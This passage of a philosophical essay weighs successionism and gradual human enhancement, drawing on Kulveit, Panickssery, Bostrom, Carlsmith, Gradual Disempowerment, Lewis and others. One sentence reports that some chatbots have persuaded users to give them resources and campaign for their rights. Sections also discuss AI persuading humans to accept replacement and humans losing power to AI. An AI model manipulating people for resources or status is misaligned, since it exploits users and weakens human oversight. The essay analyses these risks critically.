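He offers no survey or experiment to test this account, and it would not refute successionism even if it were correct, because a belief people hold for comfort can still be true. His opponents could explain his view in a similar way, since it is also comforting to think that nobody could ever deserve to replace us. But the account gives people who work on AI a reason to examine successionism more carefully if they notice that it makes them feel better about their jobs.

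Kulveit's direct arguments are more useful. He says successionists often defend the modest claim that some handover might one day be good, then write as if they had shown that the likely handover would be good. Bostrom's valley has the same gap, because the existence of good land somewhere doesn't mean that a particular road leads the villagers there. Kulveit also warns that machines may become persuasive long before they become wise. Some chatbots have already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for their rights, so an AI convincing us that it is a worthy heir would be poor evidence that it is one.

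Kulveit also argues that our extinction would betray past generations, who suffered to bring us here. This is less convincing, because our ancestors would also have objected to much of modern life, including many things we are right to keep. He is more convincing when he says that most people want their children to inherit the future. Anyone who wanted to replace humanity would therefore have to force or trick them.

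Kulveit leaves open the possibility of an eventual handover. He thinks individuals could become much wiser, and that humanity as a whole has even more room to improve. If a wiser humanity chose to step aside after long reflection, he would see that as very different from losing the world to whichever machines happened to win a race. People can reverse a decision to wait, but not a handover that ends humanity.

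## Whether many small acceptable steps add up to an acceptable change

Kulveit would object less to a handover that a wiser humanity had chosen after long reflection. The AI researcher Nina Panickssery cares more about how the successors come to exist. In her 2025 essay "Why I Am Not a Successionist", she rejects replacement by AI but accepts a very gradual improvement of humanity, provided that each generation endorses and gives rise to the next, and that there is no particular moment when one group replaces another.

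Panickssery grants that it would be hard to justify a theory in which only biological humans have value. She objects to replacement because she prefers her own kind, which she compares to preferring her own family. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She doesn't expect strangers to prefer her family to theirs, but she thinks most people want descendants of their own and would join her in resisting replacement.

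### Panickssery's cases

Her model of acceptable change is the evolution of humans from chimps (strictly, from an ancestor shared with chimps). She contrasts this with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat. Eventually the llamas become very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet.

Some people have told her that if she approves of chimps evolving into humans, she should also approve of faithfully simulating such a process at enormous speed. A computer would hold copies of her and her family, run their lives and those of their descendants, and then release the remote descendants to repopulate the world. She thinks this might be fine if the simulation had no bugs and the copies' lives were as real as ours. The simulation would have to include every life in between, because she values her children for their own sake, whether or not they produce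 grandchildren.

She also imagines editing her own genes, one at a time, until she has become her own remote descendant. She is unsure but leans towards accepting this, if she could seriously reflect on and endorse each step.

The cases combine five conditions in different ways:

| Case | Descent | Endorsement | No displacement | Full lives in between | Slow | Her view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
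| Chimps evolve into humans | Yes | No | Yes, on the whole | Yes | Yes | Acceptable |
| Llamas supplant chimps | No | No | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unacceptable |
| Fast simulation | Yes, through copies | Not stated | Yes, if nobody outside is in the way | Yes | Only from the inside | Perhaps acceptable |
| Gene-by-gene editing | Not in the usual sense | Yes | Yes | One continuous life | Not stated | Perhaps acceptable |

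The chimps endorsed nothing, the simulation is fast, and self-editing involves no births, so Panickssery is willing, at least tentatively, to do without endorsement, a slow pace or ordinary descent in some cases. She never accepts displacement. But the llama story breaks at least three conditions at once, so we can't tell from it alone which one makes the outcome bad.

### Changing one condition at a time

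Suppose change is slow, descent is unbroken and each engineered generation endorses the next, but only one family in a hundred engineers its children. These children prosper and buy up the land, and within ten generations the other families have died out for lack of homes and work. Everyone alive at the end descends from present people, but for the families that died out, this is like the llama story, except that cousins take the role of the llamas. Natural selection is similar in that some animals leave many descendants and others leave none, so Panickssery's favourite example was harsher for the animals than it sounds. Someone who cares about their own relatives needs more than the survival of the human lineage as a whole.

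People may need to endorse a change only when someone is directing it, because whoever directs it could have asked them. If a government altered every embryo against the parents' wishes, most people would be appalled, even though the children would still be their parents' children and nobody would die early. Nobody feels this way about evolution, which also changes people without their consent, probably because evolution is not an agent. One reader of the essay similarly observed that most people think it worse for humans to destroy an ecosystem on purpose than for the same thing to happen by accident.

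However, a generation does not endorse anything the way one person does. Another reader pointed out that most people might decide, after reflection, that having an unenhanced child was a form of child abuse. The generation as a whole would then approve of the next step, but parents who wanted unenhanced children would lose that choice.

To consider descent alone, suppose the llamas never sterilise anyone, and the chimps die out content because they would rather look after llamas than have young. Nobody uses force, as in Alexander's story of people who prefer the company of machines, but the outcome would still go against Panickssery's preference for her own kind. A third reader asked her what "kind" meant, and whether she would mind if her grandchildren adopted a genetically very distant human, or a clever and sociable alien. Most families regard adopted children as fully their own, so much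 of what people value in descent may be upbringing, which does not require shared genes.

The same reader said that anyone who is happy for grandchildren to replace them is already a successionist in a sense, and that the only remaining question is on what terms they would accept other successors. This goes too far, because someone can welcome being replaced by their grandchildren without being open to other successors at all, just as a woman can leave her house to her daughter without being willing to sell it.

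A variant of the simulation tests whether the lives in between matter. Suppose a computer skips a thousand generations, calculates only the genes and memories of the last one, and has a factory build those people. They match the descendants the full simulation would have produced. Panickssery would object that the people in between never lived. This objection concerns the good lives along the way, and a person could share it without caring about descent. In practice the two concerns are hard to separate, because skipping the lives in between also breaks the line of descent.

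The speed of the change depends on who is measuring it. A thousand generations might pass in the simulation in a week, but inside it each child would still take about twenty years to grow up, and parents would have time to think. Panickssery is willing to consider the simulation, which suggests that she does not care about clock time as such. People who had stayed outside would care about it a great deal, because they would have only a week to prepare for neighbours 25,000 years ahead of them.

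### Why every step can pass and the whole can fail

None of these conditions limits how far humanity may change in total. Panickssery's rule compares each generation only with the next, and this kind of approval need not be transitive. If A would accept B as an heir and B would accept C, A might still reject C. In the same way, every house in a row from London to Edinburgh can be within a mile of the next, though the first and last are hundreds of miles apart.

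Suppose each generation keeps 98% of what matters to the one before, and accepts its immediate heirs if they keep more than 95%. The first generation also rejects any descendants, however distant, who keep less than 50% of what matters to it. After *n* generations, the share of what matters to the first generation that remains is 0.98 to the power *n*.

| Generation | Share of the founders that remains | Do its parents accept it? | Would the founders accept it? |
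| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 98% | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 82% | Yes | Yes |
| 34 | 50.3% | Yes | Yes |
| 35 | 49.3% | Yes | No |
| 100 | 13% | Yes | No |

Each generation easily passes the parents' test, but generations from the 35th onwards fail the founders' test, even though nobody has broken a rule or made a mistake. That takes about 875 years if a generation lasts 25 years. The parents' test would allow even faster change. If each generation kept 95.1%, generations from the 14th onwards would fail the founders' test.

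The example assumes that all the steps are the same size and that people never recover what they lose, but neither has to be true. If the first generation lost 2% and each later one lost half the percentage that the previous one did, the founders' share would level off at about 96%. People can also bring things back, as they did when they turned Hebrew from a language of prayer and scholarship into one that children grow up speaking. Small steps don't always add up to a large change, but parents who look only at their own children can't tell whether the changes are levelling off.

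The final generation may disagree with the founders as strongly as the founders would disagree with it. If new traits have replaced the lost ones, only about 49% of what matters to generation 35 was present in the founders. If generation 35 judged the founders by the same rule the founders used, it would reject them and regard a return to the original condition as a disaster.

Each of the three judges has authority over a different question. The founders can say whether their own wish for continuity came true, the parents in each generation can say whether a step seems acceptable to those who have to take it, and the final generation can say whether its own life is good. A person who wants humanity to continue has to decide which question they are asking, and Panickssery's rule gives the decision to the parents.

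### The heap and the spectrum

The founders' limit of 50% is artificially sharp, since hardly anyone would accept descendants who keep 50.3% of what the founders cared about and reject those who keep 49.3%. The example resembles the sorites, or paradox of the heap, which also arose in the debate about uploading. Most philosophers answer that "heap" is vague, with clear cases at each end and unclear ones in between. The same may be true of "acceptable descendant". But vagueness about generation 35 does not make generation 100 acceptable, because by then 87% of what the founders cared about has been lost.

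The problem takes another form if each generation thinks the next step is an improvement and doesn't merely tolerate it. Philosophers call this a spectrum argument. Temkin (2014) illustrates it in *Rethinking the Good* with two questions he has put to thousands of people. The first is whether it would be better to suffer a certain pain or a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long. He estimates that over 95% choose the shorter pain.

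He then asks people to compare two very long lives. One contains fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating torture, which the person afterwards forgets. The other contains sixteen bites a month and no torture. Again, over 95% agree, and they prefer the life with the extra bite however long the lives last. But if a slightly milder and much longer pain is always worse, a series of such pains leads from the torture to the extra bite, each worse than the last. If "better than" is transitive, the life with the torture must then be better than the life with the extra bite.

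Temkin credits the first argument of this type to the philosopher Stuart Rachels. In *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, Carlson quotes a version by Rachels that uses only 26 pains, labelled A to Z. A is a year of agony, each later pain is slightly milder than the one before and lasts a hundred times as long, and Z is a mild pain that lasts 10⁵⁰ years.

In a similar series for humanity, each generation gives up 2% of its inherited character in return for ten more years of healthy life. After a hundred generations, people live a thousand years longer and keep 13% of what the founders valued. A founder might approve of each exchange on its own and still refuse to make them all at once.

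Rachels (1998) concludes that "better than" is not transitive. One possible reason is that different factors matter in different comparisons. When parents compare themselves with their children, the extra ten years may be all that matters, but when the founders look at generation 100, they may ask whether these are still their people. Temkin used to draw the same conclusion as Rachels, but now says only that several very plausible beliefs conflict. He compares himself to a juggler who must drop one of his fragile balls and can't decide which.

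Others think that people make mistakes when they compare neighbouring cases. *Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample* attributes the circle of preferences partly to a mental shortcut called similarity-based decision-making. If two options are nearly alike in one respect, people tend to ignore that respect and decide by the other. The paper is about pain, but it is easy to imagine parents using the same shortcut. If each generation of parents ignores a 2% loss because it is small, the losses will add up without ever having influenced a decision.

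Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, defends transitivity by comparing every pain with the original torture. He argues that if a long enough extension always makes up for a slight drop in intensity when people compare neighbouring pains, it should also do so when they compare each pain with the torture. The unwelcome conclusion then follows without transitivity, so giving up transitivity would not avoid it. In the series of generations, a founder who compared every exchange with the original state would probably find some point at which another ten years no longer made up for another 2%.

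That point may be impossible to locate. *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?* (Thomas, 2021) suggests that in at least some spectrum arguments, each claim that the next case is better is true or nearly true. People can safely combine a few nearly true claims, but a long chain of them can lead to a conclusion that is far from true. If this applies to human change, people should trust their judgement over two or three steps, but compare the start and end directly when there are a hundred.

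Economists and policymakers rely on transitivity when they improve things piece by piece. Marginal Revolution's short review, *Rethinking the Good, by Larry Temkin* (2012), explains that people who believe in transitivity will expect many piecemeal improvements to add up to something desirable, while those who doubt it will want to judge whole societies. But transitivity, even if true, guarantees a desirable result only if every step is judged by the same standard. Generation 34 approves of the next step by its own standard, but a founder with transitive preferences could reject it. Humanity could therefore become something its founders would have hated, even if everyone along the way had consistent preferences.

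### When the change alters the judge

The philosopher L. A. Paul studies a similar shift of standards in individual lives. She calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they can learn in no other way and changes the standards by which they judge it. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) gives the example of parenthood. People learn what it is like for them only by having a child, and many parents then come to prefer having had that particular child, a preference they could not have consulted beforehand because the choice created it.

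In *The Transformative Experience*, Paul describes such decisions as attempts by a current self to do what is best for a future self. The two may want different things. People who have already made the choice can say how they feel about it. But the physicist Sean Carroll, introducing an interview with Paul on his podcast Mindscape, cautions that their answers do not settle whether the choice is good by the standards of people who have yet to make it.

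A reader of Panickssery's essay reported that in 2010 they would have been horrified by the changes to come, which they resisted for months. By 2025 they fully endorsed those changes, and expected more that would seem horrifying now and welcome later. The reader approved of each change afterward, but not always beforehand. Panickssery's rule requires each generation to approve of the *next* one, so a history like this would fail it.

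People's approval of a change after they have undergone it can also be worthless as evidence that the change was good. An implant might make its wearers dull and obedient but also pleased with the implant. They would all recommend it, but their recommendations would be evidence only that the implant had this effect. Their approval would be more persuasive if they could give reasons that their earlier selves could follow. Someone who has given up a prejudice can usually do this by pointing to facts they had ignored or people they had treated unfairly.

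Blackford does not think transformation is a reason to refuse enhancement. People already choose to become parents, doctors and soldiers, knowing that their values will change. Children want to grow up even though they sense that adults care about different things. We would have to refuse if we wanted our values never to change, but he doubts that many people want this. He adds that if our ancestors had foreseen some changes we now welcome, such as the weakening of many sexual taboos and many old reasons for going to war, they might have blocked them.

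This is a good reason not to give the founders a permanent veto. It is weaker as evidence that future changes will be good, because we would probably be glad to have our present values whatever they were.

Blackford worries about radical enhancement because nobody has yet been through it. He borrows the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between aspirations and adventures. A medical student has an aspiration, and can watch doctors at work and ask them for advice. A young American who travels around Europe to "find herself" is on an adventure and does not know what she will come to value. Radical enhancement would at present be a dangerous adventure. It is "doubly unknown" because it would change people's values and nobody has observed how. Societies have even less guidance than individuals, though some can watch what happens in others that changed earlier.

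He therefore argues that people should approach radical enhancement through moderate enhancement, pausing repeatedly to take stock and decide whether to go on. This would turn part of the adventure into an aspiration. If a few thousand people lived in good health to 130, everyone else could see whether they had become bored, timid or indifferent to their families before deciding whether to follow them.

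The stocktakes would catch mistakes that people could still recognise, but not a gradual shift that everyone welcomed, because each stocktake would use the standards of people who had already changed. Blackford accepts this. He regards the transformation of the species over relatively few generations as a metamorphosis rather than a death, and thinks there is no duty to remain human. But he also says that enhancement should not undermine the empathy and social bonds between people, a condition that does not depend on the latest generation's tastes. Founders who wanted to protect more could add other conditions, but the list would work only if later generations were willing to keep using it.

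### What slowness is good for

People may want change to be slow because slowness protects them from mistakes, or because they value it in itself. To tell which, we can ask them to imagine that every change is guaranteed to turn out exactly as planned. Those who wanted only protection would then accept faster change. Others might still object because they want grandparents to understand their grandchildren, or want people to have time to enjoy one way of living before the next arrives.

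Panickssery mostly wants to protect humanity. She thinks that biology and evolution already provide a reliable process of improvement and reflection, and that looking for a faster one isn't worth the risk of spoiling it. "Reliable" is too strong, since evolution involves no reflection and most species have gone extinct. But humanity has survived ordinary biological change so far.

Slow change protects people only if they use the time to look for errors. Suppose doctors alter embryos in a way that causes dementia at fifty. If they treat a few volunteers' children and wait fifty years, the damage stays within a few families. If they instead extend the treatment steadily to the whole population over the same fifty years, every newborn will carry the fault by the time the first patients fall ill.

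Small risks also accumulate. If each step has a 1% chance of destroying something irreplaceable, a hundred steps have a 63% chance of doing so at least once. Waiting longer between steps helps only if people use the time to reduce the risk. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, make a similar observation about smoking. If every cigarette carries the same small chance of starting a cancer, a smoker who considers only the next cigarette faces the same choice each time and may never find a reason to stop.

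The puzzle of the self-torturer comes from Quinn (1990). Someone wears a device that delivers an electric current and has a thousand settings above zero. Neighbouring settings feel the same. In Tenenbaum and Raffman's version, she receives $100,000 each time she moves up one setting, and she can never move down. Each move seems worth the money, but she ends up in so much pain that she would give it all back to return to zero.

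In Quinn's original story, the self-torturer can advance only one setting a week, so he takes more than nineteen years to reach the top. Each week he can try out other settings before he decides. All this time and information do not protect him, because he cannot reverse a choice once he has made it.

According to White (2017), the most common solution to the self-torturer puzzle is to choose a reasonable stopping point at the beginning and keep to it. White finds this incomplete because its defenders must also explain, among other things, why the self-torturer should not revise his plan when he reaches that point. The difficulty is greater for humanity, because the people who reach the stopping point will not be the ones who chose it, and so will not have the self-torturer's possible reason for stopping, that he feels bound by his own resolution.

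Tenenbaum and Raffman's solution relies on what they call vague projects, which have no definite moment of completion. Staying reasonably free of pain is one such project. The self-torturer's moves ruin it together, though no single move does, so she has to stop somewhere but not at any particular setting. Keeping humanity recognisable to its founders could be a vague project too, but each generation could then take one more step and leave it to the next generation to stop.

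A generation that wanted to stop would not have to prove that the next step was worse. Handfield (2013) proposes in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* that people may reasonably keep what they have when they can't rank it against the alternative. They might, for example, be unable to rank a longer life with less of their inherited character against the life they have now.

People can reverse a change only if they have the means and want to. They can stop taking a drug, and a society could store unmodified embryos or leave some communities unaltered in case it came to regret a genetic change. But if the change had also altered what people wanted, they might choose not to use the embryos. Reversibility helps most during the first few steps, while people still remember what they gave up and some of them miss it.

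One reader of Panickssery's essay proposed giving everything within a billion light years to people who want ordinary flourishing lives for their friends and families, and everything beyond that to transhumanists. Another reader thought there were many positions between these two, and suggested that people differ in their "comfortable speed". This second reader did not want to go too fast, lose important things, cut lives short or make people grow up sooner than they would like, but also did not want anyone to limit the destination. For someone with these preferences, going slowly has value beyond preventing mistakes.

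One person can't easily change at a comfortable speed alone. People who prefer to go slowly still depend on the same jobs, hospitals and laws as everyone else, so the people who change fastest will partly set the pace for the rest. The reader asked how far behind the frontier people can stay and still live a nice life, and how much society should subsidise those who would rather wait for the second generation of uploading technology. They also asked how much risk the people at the front may take, and how much agreement they need before they move.

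## Who would control the change, and what control costs

If the people who change fastest set the pace for everyone else, humanity could end up somewhere nobody chose. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argues that past progress doesn't justify expecting things to turn out well anyway. Many people do expect this, since evolution has led from microbes to creatures that can think and laugh, and the last few centuries have brought longer and richer lives. Bostrom calls this expectation the Panglossian view, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*.

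Progress so far may have been luck. Suppose that life dies out on 99.9% of the planets where it begins, before intelligent beings evolve. Intelligent beings on the remaining planets will still find a long history of success behind them, because they could not have evolved on the others. Even if our progress was bound to happen, the conditions that produced it may not last.

### How complexity could grow while value disappears

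Bostrom describes two futures in which evolution goes on producing ever more intricate and capable forms of organisation, and everything people care about vanishes.

He calls one of them the Mindless Outsourcers. People upload their minds and make many copies. Engineers then learn to separate the parts of a mind and connect them to parts of other minds. An upload no longer needs to know arithmetic to do its accounts, because it can hire an arithmetic module. Later it hires a language module, and finally an executive module to make its personal decisions. More efficient competitors drive out the uploads that prefer to do their own thinking. The economy booms, but eventually nobody is conscious. Bostrom objects to this outcome because no one is left to benefit from the wealth. He doesn't mind that machines have replaced biological people, since he thinks a conscious machine matters as much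 as a person does.

In the other future, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers remain conscious but do only repetitive labour that improves "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Humour, friendship, sport and music suited our ancestors' way of life, but they may be a waste of time in a different economy.

Bostrom's "eudaemonic agents" are beings that stay conscious and enjoy such things for their own sake. They compete with fitness-maximisers, which do whatever best spreads their own kind. "Fitness" here does not imply merit. Nobody would call it good if a plague killed every mammal, even though the germs would have proved fitter.

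People today do not try to have as many offspring as possible. A man who did would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and few men do. Human reproduction is also slow, which has allowed the economy to grow faster than the population. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would already be an adult. Bostrom thinks such a population might double within days. No economy could grow that fast, so average income would fall to subsistence level, where even a small indulgence can be fatal.

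One hope is that play and art would survive as ways of showing off. A peacock's tail impresses peahens because only a healthy peacock can grow one, and human wit and dancing may have similar origins. Bostrom isn't reassured, because much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need. Auditors might also inspect a mind directly, much as lenders check bank statements rather than expensive watches. And some displays, such as macho posturing, have little value in themselves.

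He argues that we have no good reason to rule out either future, but he does not predict that either will happen. His argument also depends on the valued traits being a disadvantage in competition. If conscious workers were better at their jobs, competition would favour consciousness.

### A small cost and a small tax

The burden only has to be small, as a toy example shows. Suppose two groups, enjoyers and maximisers, are equally productive. Maximisers reinvest everything, so their resources grow by 20% each generation. Enjoyers spend 5% of their output on music, company and rest, so theirs grow by 14%. Enjoyers start with 99% of the world's resources. After *n* generations, the ratio of their resources to the maximisers' is 99 × 0.95ⁿ.

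| Generation | Enjoyers' share if enjoyment costs 5% | Enjoyers' share if it costs 2.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 50 | 88% | 97% |
| 100 | 37% | 89% |
| 150 | 4% | 69% |
| 200 | 0.3% | 38% |

With a cost of 5%, the maximisers own more than half of everything by generation 90. Halving the cost roughly doubles the time this takes but doesn't prevent it. Ninety generations last about 2,250 years for humans, but would last only three months for uploads that copied themselves daily.

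As long as there are new resources to find, the enjoyers grow richer in absolute terms while becoming a smaller fraction of a growing world. Bostrom distinguishes this outcome from one in which they run out of resources and die. He considers both disastrous, because the maximisers would use up matter and energy that could have supported good lives. Someone who only wants humanity to continue might accept the milder outcome if the enjoyers were safe. Bostrom doubts that they would be, since their powerful neighbours might eventually take their property.

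It is hard to stop maximisers from appearing. Error checks could prevent random changes when minds are copied, but minds also change as they grow and learn, and a society that forbade this would stagnate. Some people already find the idea of becoming a maximiser attractive. When Bostrom announced his essay on a mailing list in 2004, one reader, Sebastian Hagen, replied that he might turn himself into an all-work mind soon after uploading, and noted that Bostrom's policies would penalise him. Michael Wilson (2004), in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, replied that nobody should be free to do this unless everyone it might affect understood and approved of the consequences.

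Bostrom prefers to change what competition rewards, by taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds. Unlike a ban, this would let outsourcing continue where it was most useful. In the toy example, suppose each group owns half of the resources. A 2.5% tax on the maximisers' output leaves them 97.5% to reinvest. If the enjoyers receive the revenue and reinvest it, they have 95% of their own output plus 2.5%, so the two groups grow equally fast and the enjoyers keep their half. In general, the necessary tax is 5% multiplied by the enjoyers' share. When they own only a tenth of the resources, a tax of 0.5% is enough. Waiting therefore lowers the necessary tax, but it also leaves the enjoyers with a smaller share to preserve.

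Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that the enjoyers could protect themselves by spending their own money on what they value. First, maximisers might rob them or influence governments to pass unfair laws. Second, some enjoyers, or their children, might become maximisers, and nothing guarantees that as many maximisers would become enjoyers. Third, a million people may all want music and laughter to exist in the distant future, but each knows that one person's contribution will make almost no difference, so they all spend their money on something else and don't get the future they wanted.

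### Why local control fails

A country that adopted the tax alone would slow its own growth. Suppose two countries start at the same size. In the first, enjoyers and maximisers each own half of the resources, and the tax keeps those shares steady. This country grows by 17% each generation, while the second, populated only by maximisers, grows by 20%. After a hundred generations, the first country has about 7% of their combined resources, and its enjoyers have less than 4%. Its government might foresee this and drop the policy long before then.

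Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run. A singleton is a world order with one independent decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a very powerful AI or even a moral code that everyone shared and enforced. It might do little more than limit the worst kinds of competition. But he admits that creating one could increase other risks, such as permanent worldwide tyranny, and he leaves open which policies make sense now.

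Countries might instead sign a treaty, but whether this would be enough depends on why the maximisers compete. In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about problems like an ordinary arms race, in which both sides would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else. Both sides therefore gain from an agreement they can trust.

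He worries more about rivals whose aims give them an advantage. People with good values can often copy a ruthless competitor's methods and use what they win for different ends. This doesn't work against what he calls locusts, beings that want growth and consumption for their own sake. A locust might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for something else couldn't copy this strategy without destroying what they hoped to use, and a locust has no reason to sign a treaty against it. The maximisers in the toy example may vote for the tax themselves if they give up music only because their rivals do, but if they care only about growth, someone has to force them to pay it.

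Carlsmith notes that some groups might also gain an advantage by not caring whether their descendants share their values, since they wouldn't spend resources making sure. A preference for continuity could therefore be one of the traits that competition removes.

A world of locusts might be less bleak than it sounds, because locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and any mind that can reflect on itself may be conscious. Carlsmith is less hopeful that such a world would contain pleasure or kindness to the weak. One reader put the chance that space favours defenders at about 80%. If it does, people could keep much of what they reached first, even if nobody restrained the locusts. Carlsmith still thinks the best futures require much restraint on competition, at least from locusts. He finds this frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children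 so that they could not overthrow him.

### Losing control without anyone taking it

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies through ordinary decisions to use AI, even if no AI tried to seize power. This kind of problem doesn't require uploads or space travel.

Economies, governments and cultures have always needed people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour, so businesses mostly employ people to make things that people want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate the public and listen to it. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. Ideas have also needed human minds to spread, so a culture that ruined its members usually disappeared with them.

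If AI did the work, paid the taxes and passed on the ideas, these pressures would weaken. A firm that insisted on human managers would lose to one that didn't, and a government that protected such firms might fall behind its rivals. People could still vote and shop, but their choices would have less and less effect.

In the milder version, people remain comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to Indigenous peoples in North America. Many Indigenous artists there now produce more elaborate traditional work than ever, but their cultures have little influence on the states where these peoples live. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford to live.

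This is a difficult case for anyone who thinks slow change is safe if people consent to each step. Nobody's body has to change, and people might welcome most of the steps, such as a cheaper accountant or a more patient tutor. Yet they could end up with as little say in important decisions as under a benevolent AI ruler, without anyone having decided to hand over power.

Possible remedies include taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mainly as stopgaps, because the more profit a limit costs, the harder people will try to evade it. With redistribution, if people live on state payments and the state no longer needs their work or taxes, they have little leverage when it stops paying. The tax in the toy example has the same weakness, since it depends on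 the government continuing to collect it as the enjoyers become less important.

It is uncertain how likely these scenarios are. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes them for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption may be wrong, because chip factories and power grids depend on working institutions, and a society whose institutions were failing might be unable to keep improving its machines. But an interruption would help people regain control only if they used it to do so.

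### One generation's power over the next

Control has its own victims. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the writer C. S. Lewis argues that when people speak of humanity's power over nature, they really mean the power of some people over others. Those who own aeroplanes can refuse to carry passengers, and can also drop bombs on them. He then adds time to the picture:

1. Each generation has power over its successors, and limits the power of its predecessors by rejecting their traditions.
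2. One generation may learn to make its descendants whatever it pleases, through selective breeding and a perfected psychology.
3. Everyone born later will then be weaker, not stronger. They may have wonderful machines, but the earlier generation will have decided how they use them.
4. Even within that generation, a few hundred planners will rule over billions of people.

Lewis calls the planners Conditioners. Teachers in the past passed on a morality that they too had to obey, like "old birds teaching young birds to fly". The Conditioners would decide what kind of conscience people should have, so they could not consult conscience in deciding. They would have only their impulses to guide them, and Lewis doubts that these would be kind.

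This last step applies only to planners who have stopped believing in any values. Voters who tax maximisers to keep music alive are acting on a value they already hold. Lewis allows for moral change that comes from within a tradition. He compares it to a great poet changing a language in its own spirit, and contrasts this with a theorist overhauling the spelling for commercial convenience. He calls the first kind of change organic and the second surgical, and admits that it can be hard to tell them apart.

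Even well-meaning planners would have power over later generations. If evolution were left alone, those generations would not control their own natures either, but at least no one would have designed them to suit someone else. The planners would have the most power if they changed what their descendants wanted, because perhaps nobody would then want to reverse the change. Jordan, in *The Invention of Man*, a response to Lewis, thinks it much more likely now than in the 1940s that people will one day be able to alter motivation.

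Habermas is concerned with parents instead of planners. A couple might choose genes for musical talent, for example, and have a daughter who would rather be a carpenter. If they had merely sent her to piano lessons, she could have argued, rebelled or later come to see the lessons differently, but she can't argue with her genes. So Habermas fears that she might not feel like the sole author of her life, or like an equal of the parents who designed her.

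Bostrom argues instead that parents should normally have the right to choose enhancements for their children. No child chooses its genes anyway, and a gift for music doesn't force anyone to play. Habermas can answer that chosen genes serve the parents' plans for the child, which genes left to chance do not. His argument is strongest against a design that suits one way of life and makes others harder. It is much weaker against a good memory or resistance to disease, which would help a carpenter as much as a pianist. The argument also counts against some ways of steering evolution. If a government engineered a love of music into every child so that music would never die out, it would impose its plans on a whole generation, as Habermas fears parents will do to one child.

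### Fixing values and letting them drift

A singleton that protected today's values might also preserve today's mistakes. If a world government in 1700 had been able to make its values permanent, slavery might still be legal. Bostrom says a singleton need not forbid experiments, since it could step in later if one went wrong. But someone has to decide what counts as going wrong, and a government that regarded slavery as natural might have stepped in to stop abolition.

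The economist Robin Hanson doubts that people should expect to keep their values. He argues that values have always drifted and that each generation would have dismayed its ancestors. A medieval peasant would be horrified by how little most Europeans now care about religion. If we don't regard our existence as a catastrophe for the peasant's world, it is hard to see why our descendants' strange values should be a catastrophe for ours.

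Like Blackford's point about our ancestors, this is a reason not to fix values permanently, but it doesn't justify accepting every change. The peasant's descendants still had human brains, fell in love and feared death. Their cultures also had to keep them alive, a safeguard that Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove.

Hanson doesn't think that all drift is harmless, either. As Kulveit and colleagues summarise his recent writing, he warns that the pressures that used to favour beneficial cultures have weakened, and that the resulting drift could do catastrophic harm. Bostrom worries that competition will be strong enough to remove everything that gives no competitive advantage, while Hanson worries that competition between cultures is too weak to remove what does damage. They could both be right, about different kinds of competition. Anyone who tried to steer evolution would then have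 to know which selection pressures to weaken and which to preserve.

Carlsmith, in *On the abolition of man* (2024), eases the conflict a little by pointing out that our values include tolerance, pluralism and helpfulness towards those who differ from us. People can't pass on these values by making everyone after them agree about everything. They still have to decide how much to tolerate, because a society that tolerates groups that would overrun it may not last.

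### Whether a preference for humans justifies restricting others

In March 2005, two economists at George Mason University debated a more immediate version of this question on their blog, Marginal Revolution. In *Transhumanism* (2005), Tyler Cowen asked readers to imagine that their children could be 1% happier all their lives, but only as highly intelligent velociraptors living on another planet. He suspected that few parents would agree. Most people want their children to resemble them to some extent, and spend a lot of time and money making that happen.

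Cowen still favoured leaving people free to enhance themselves and their children. But he saw a problem with letting each family decide, because every parent wants a more competitive child and "at the end humanity is very different". He wanted a theory that gave some weight to identity without letting it block medical progress, and said he didn't have one.

Alex Tabarrok replied in *More Transhumanism* (2005) that many parents had already made a similar choice. Poor immigrants move to America for their children's sake, and the children grow up as Americans, with a language and manners their parents never quite master. Tabarrok thought that parents who refused a much happier child because it would be unlike them would be putting themselves first, which he called monstrous. Fortunately, he wrote, each generation would change only a little, so parents would agree to it, and the changes would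 be dramatic after ten generations. He regarded this gradual change, which Cowen had seen as a problem, as the solution.

Ramez Naam, who wrote a book on enhancement, argued in *Transhumanism, Parenting, and Identity* that people make bolder choices for themselves than for their children, especially in their twenties. He predicted that far more young adults than embryos would undergo radical gene therapy, even though altering trillions of cells is much harder than altering one. If he is right, many of the most radical changes will at least have the consent of those who undergo them.

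In another reply, *Identity and Transhumanism*, Tabarrok conceded that one person's transformation can affect others. If he became a velociraptor, he wrote, others might have little choice but to follow, even if they would rather not. He also accepted that some people prefer human beings as they are, but denied that this preference justifies regulation, taxes or subsidies. His identity as a professor at George Mason mattered to him, but it gave him no absolute right to the job. He understood why people in Quebec wanted to discourage the use of English, but didn't think they had a right to prevent it.

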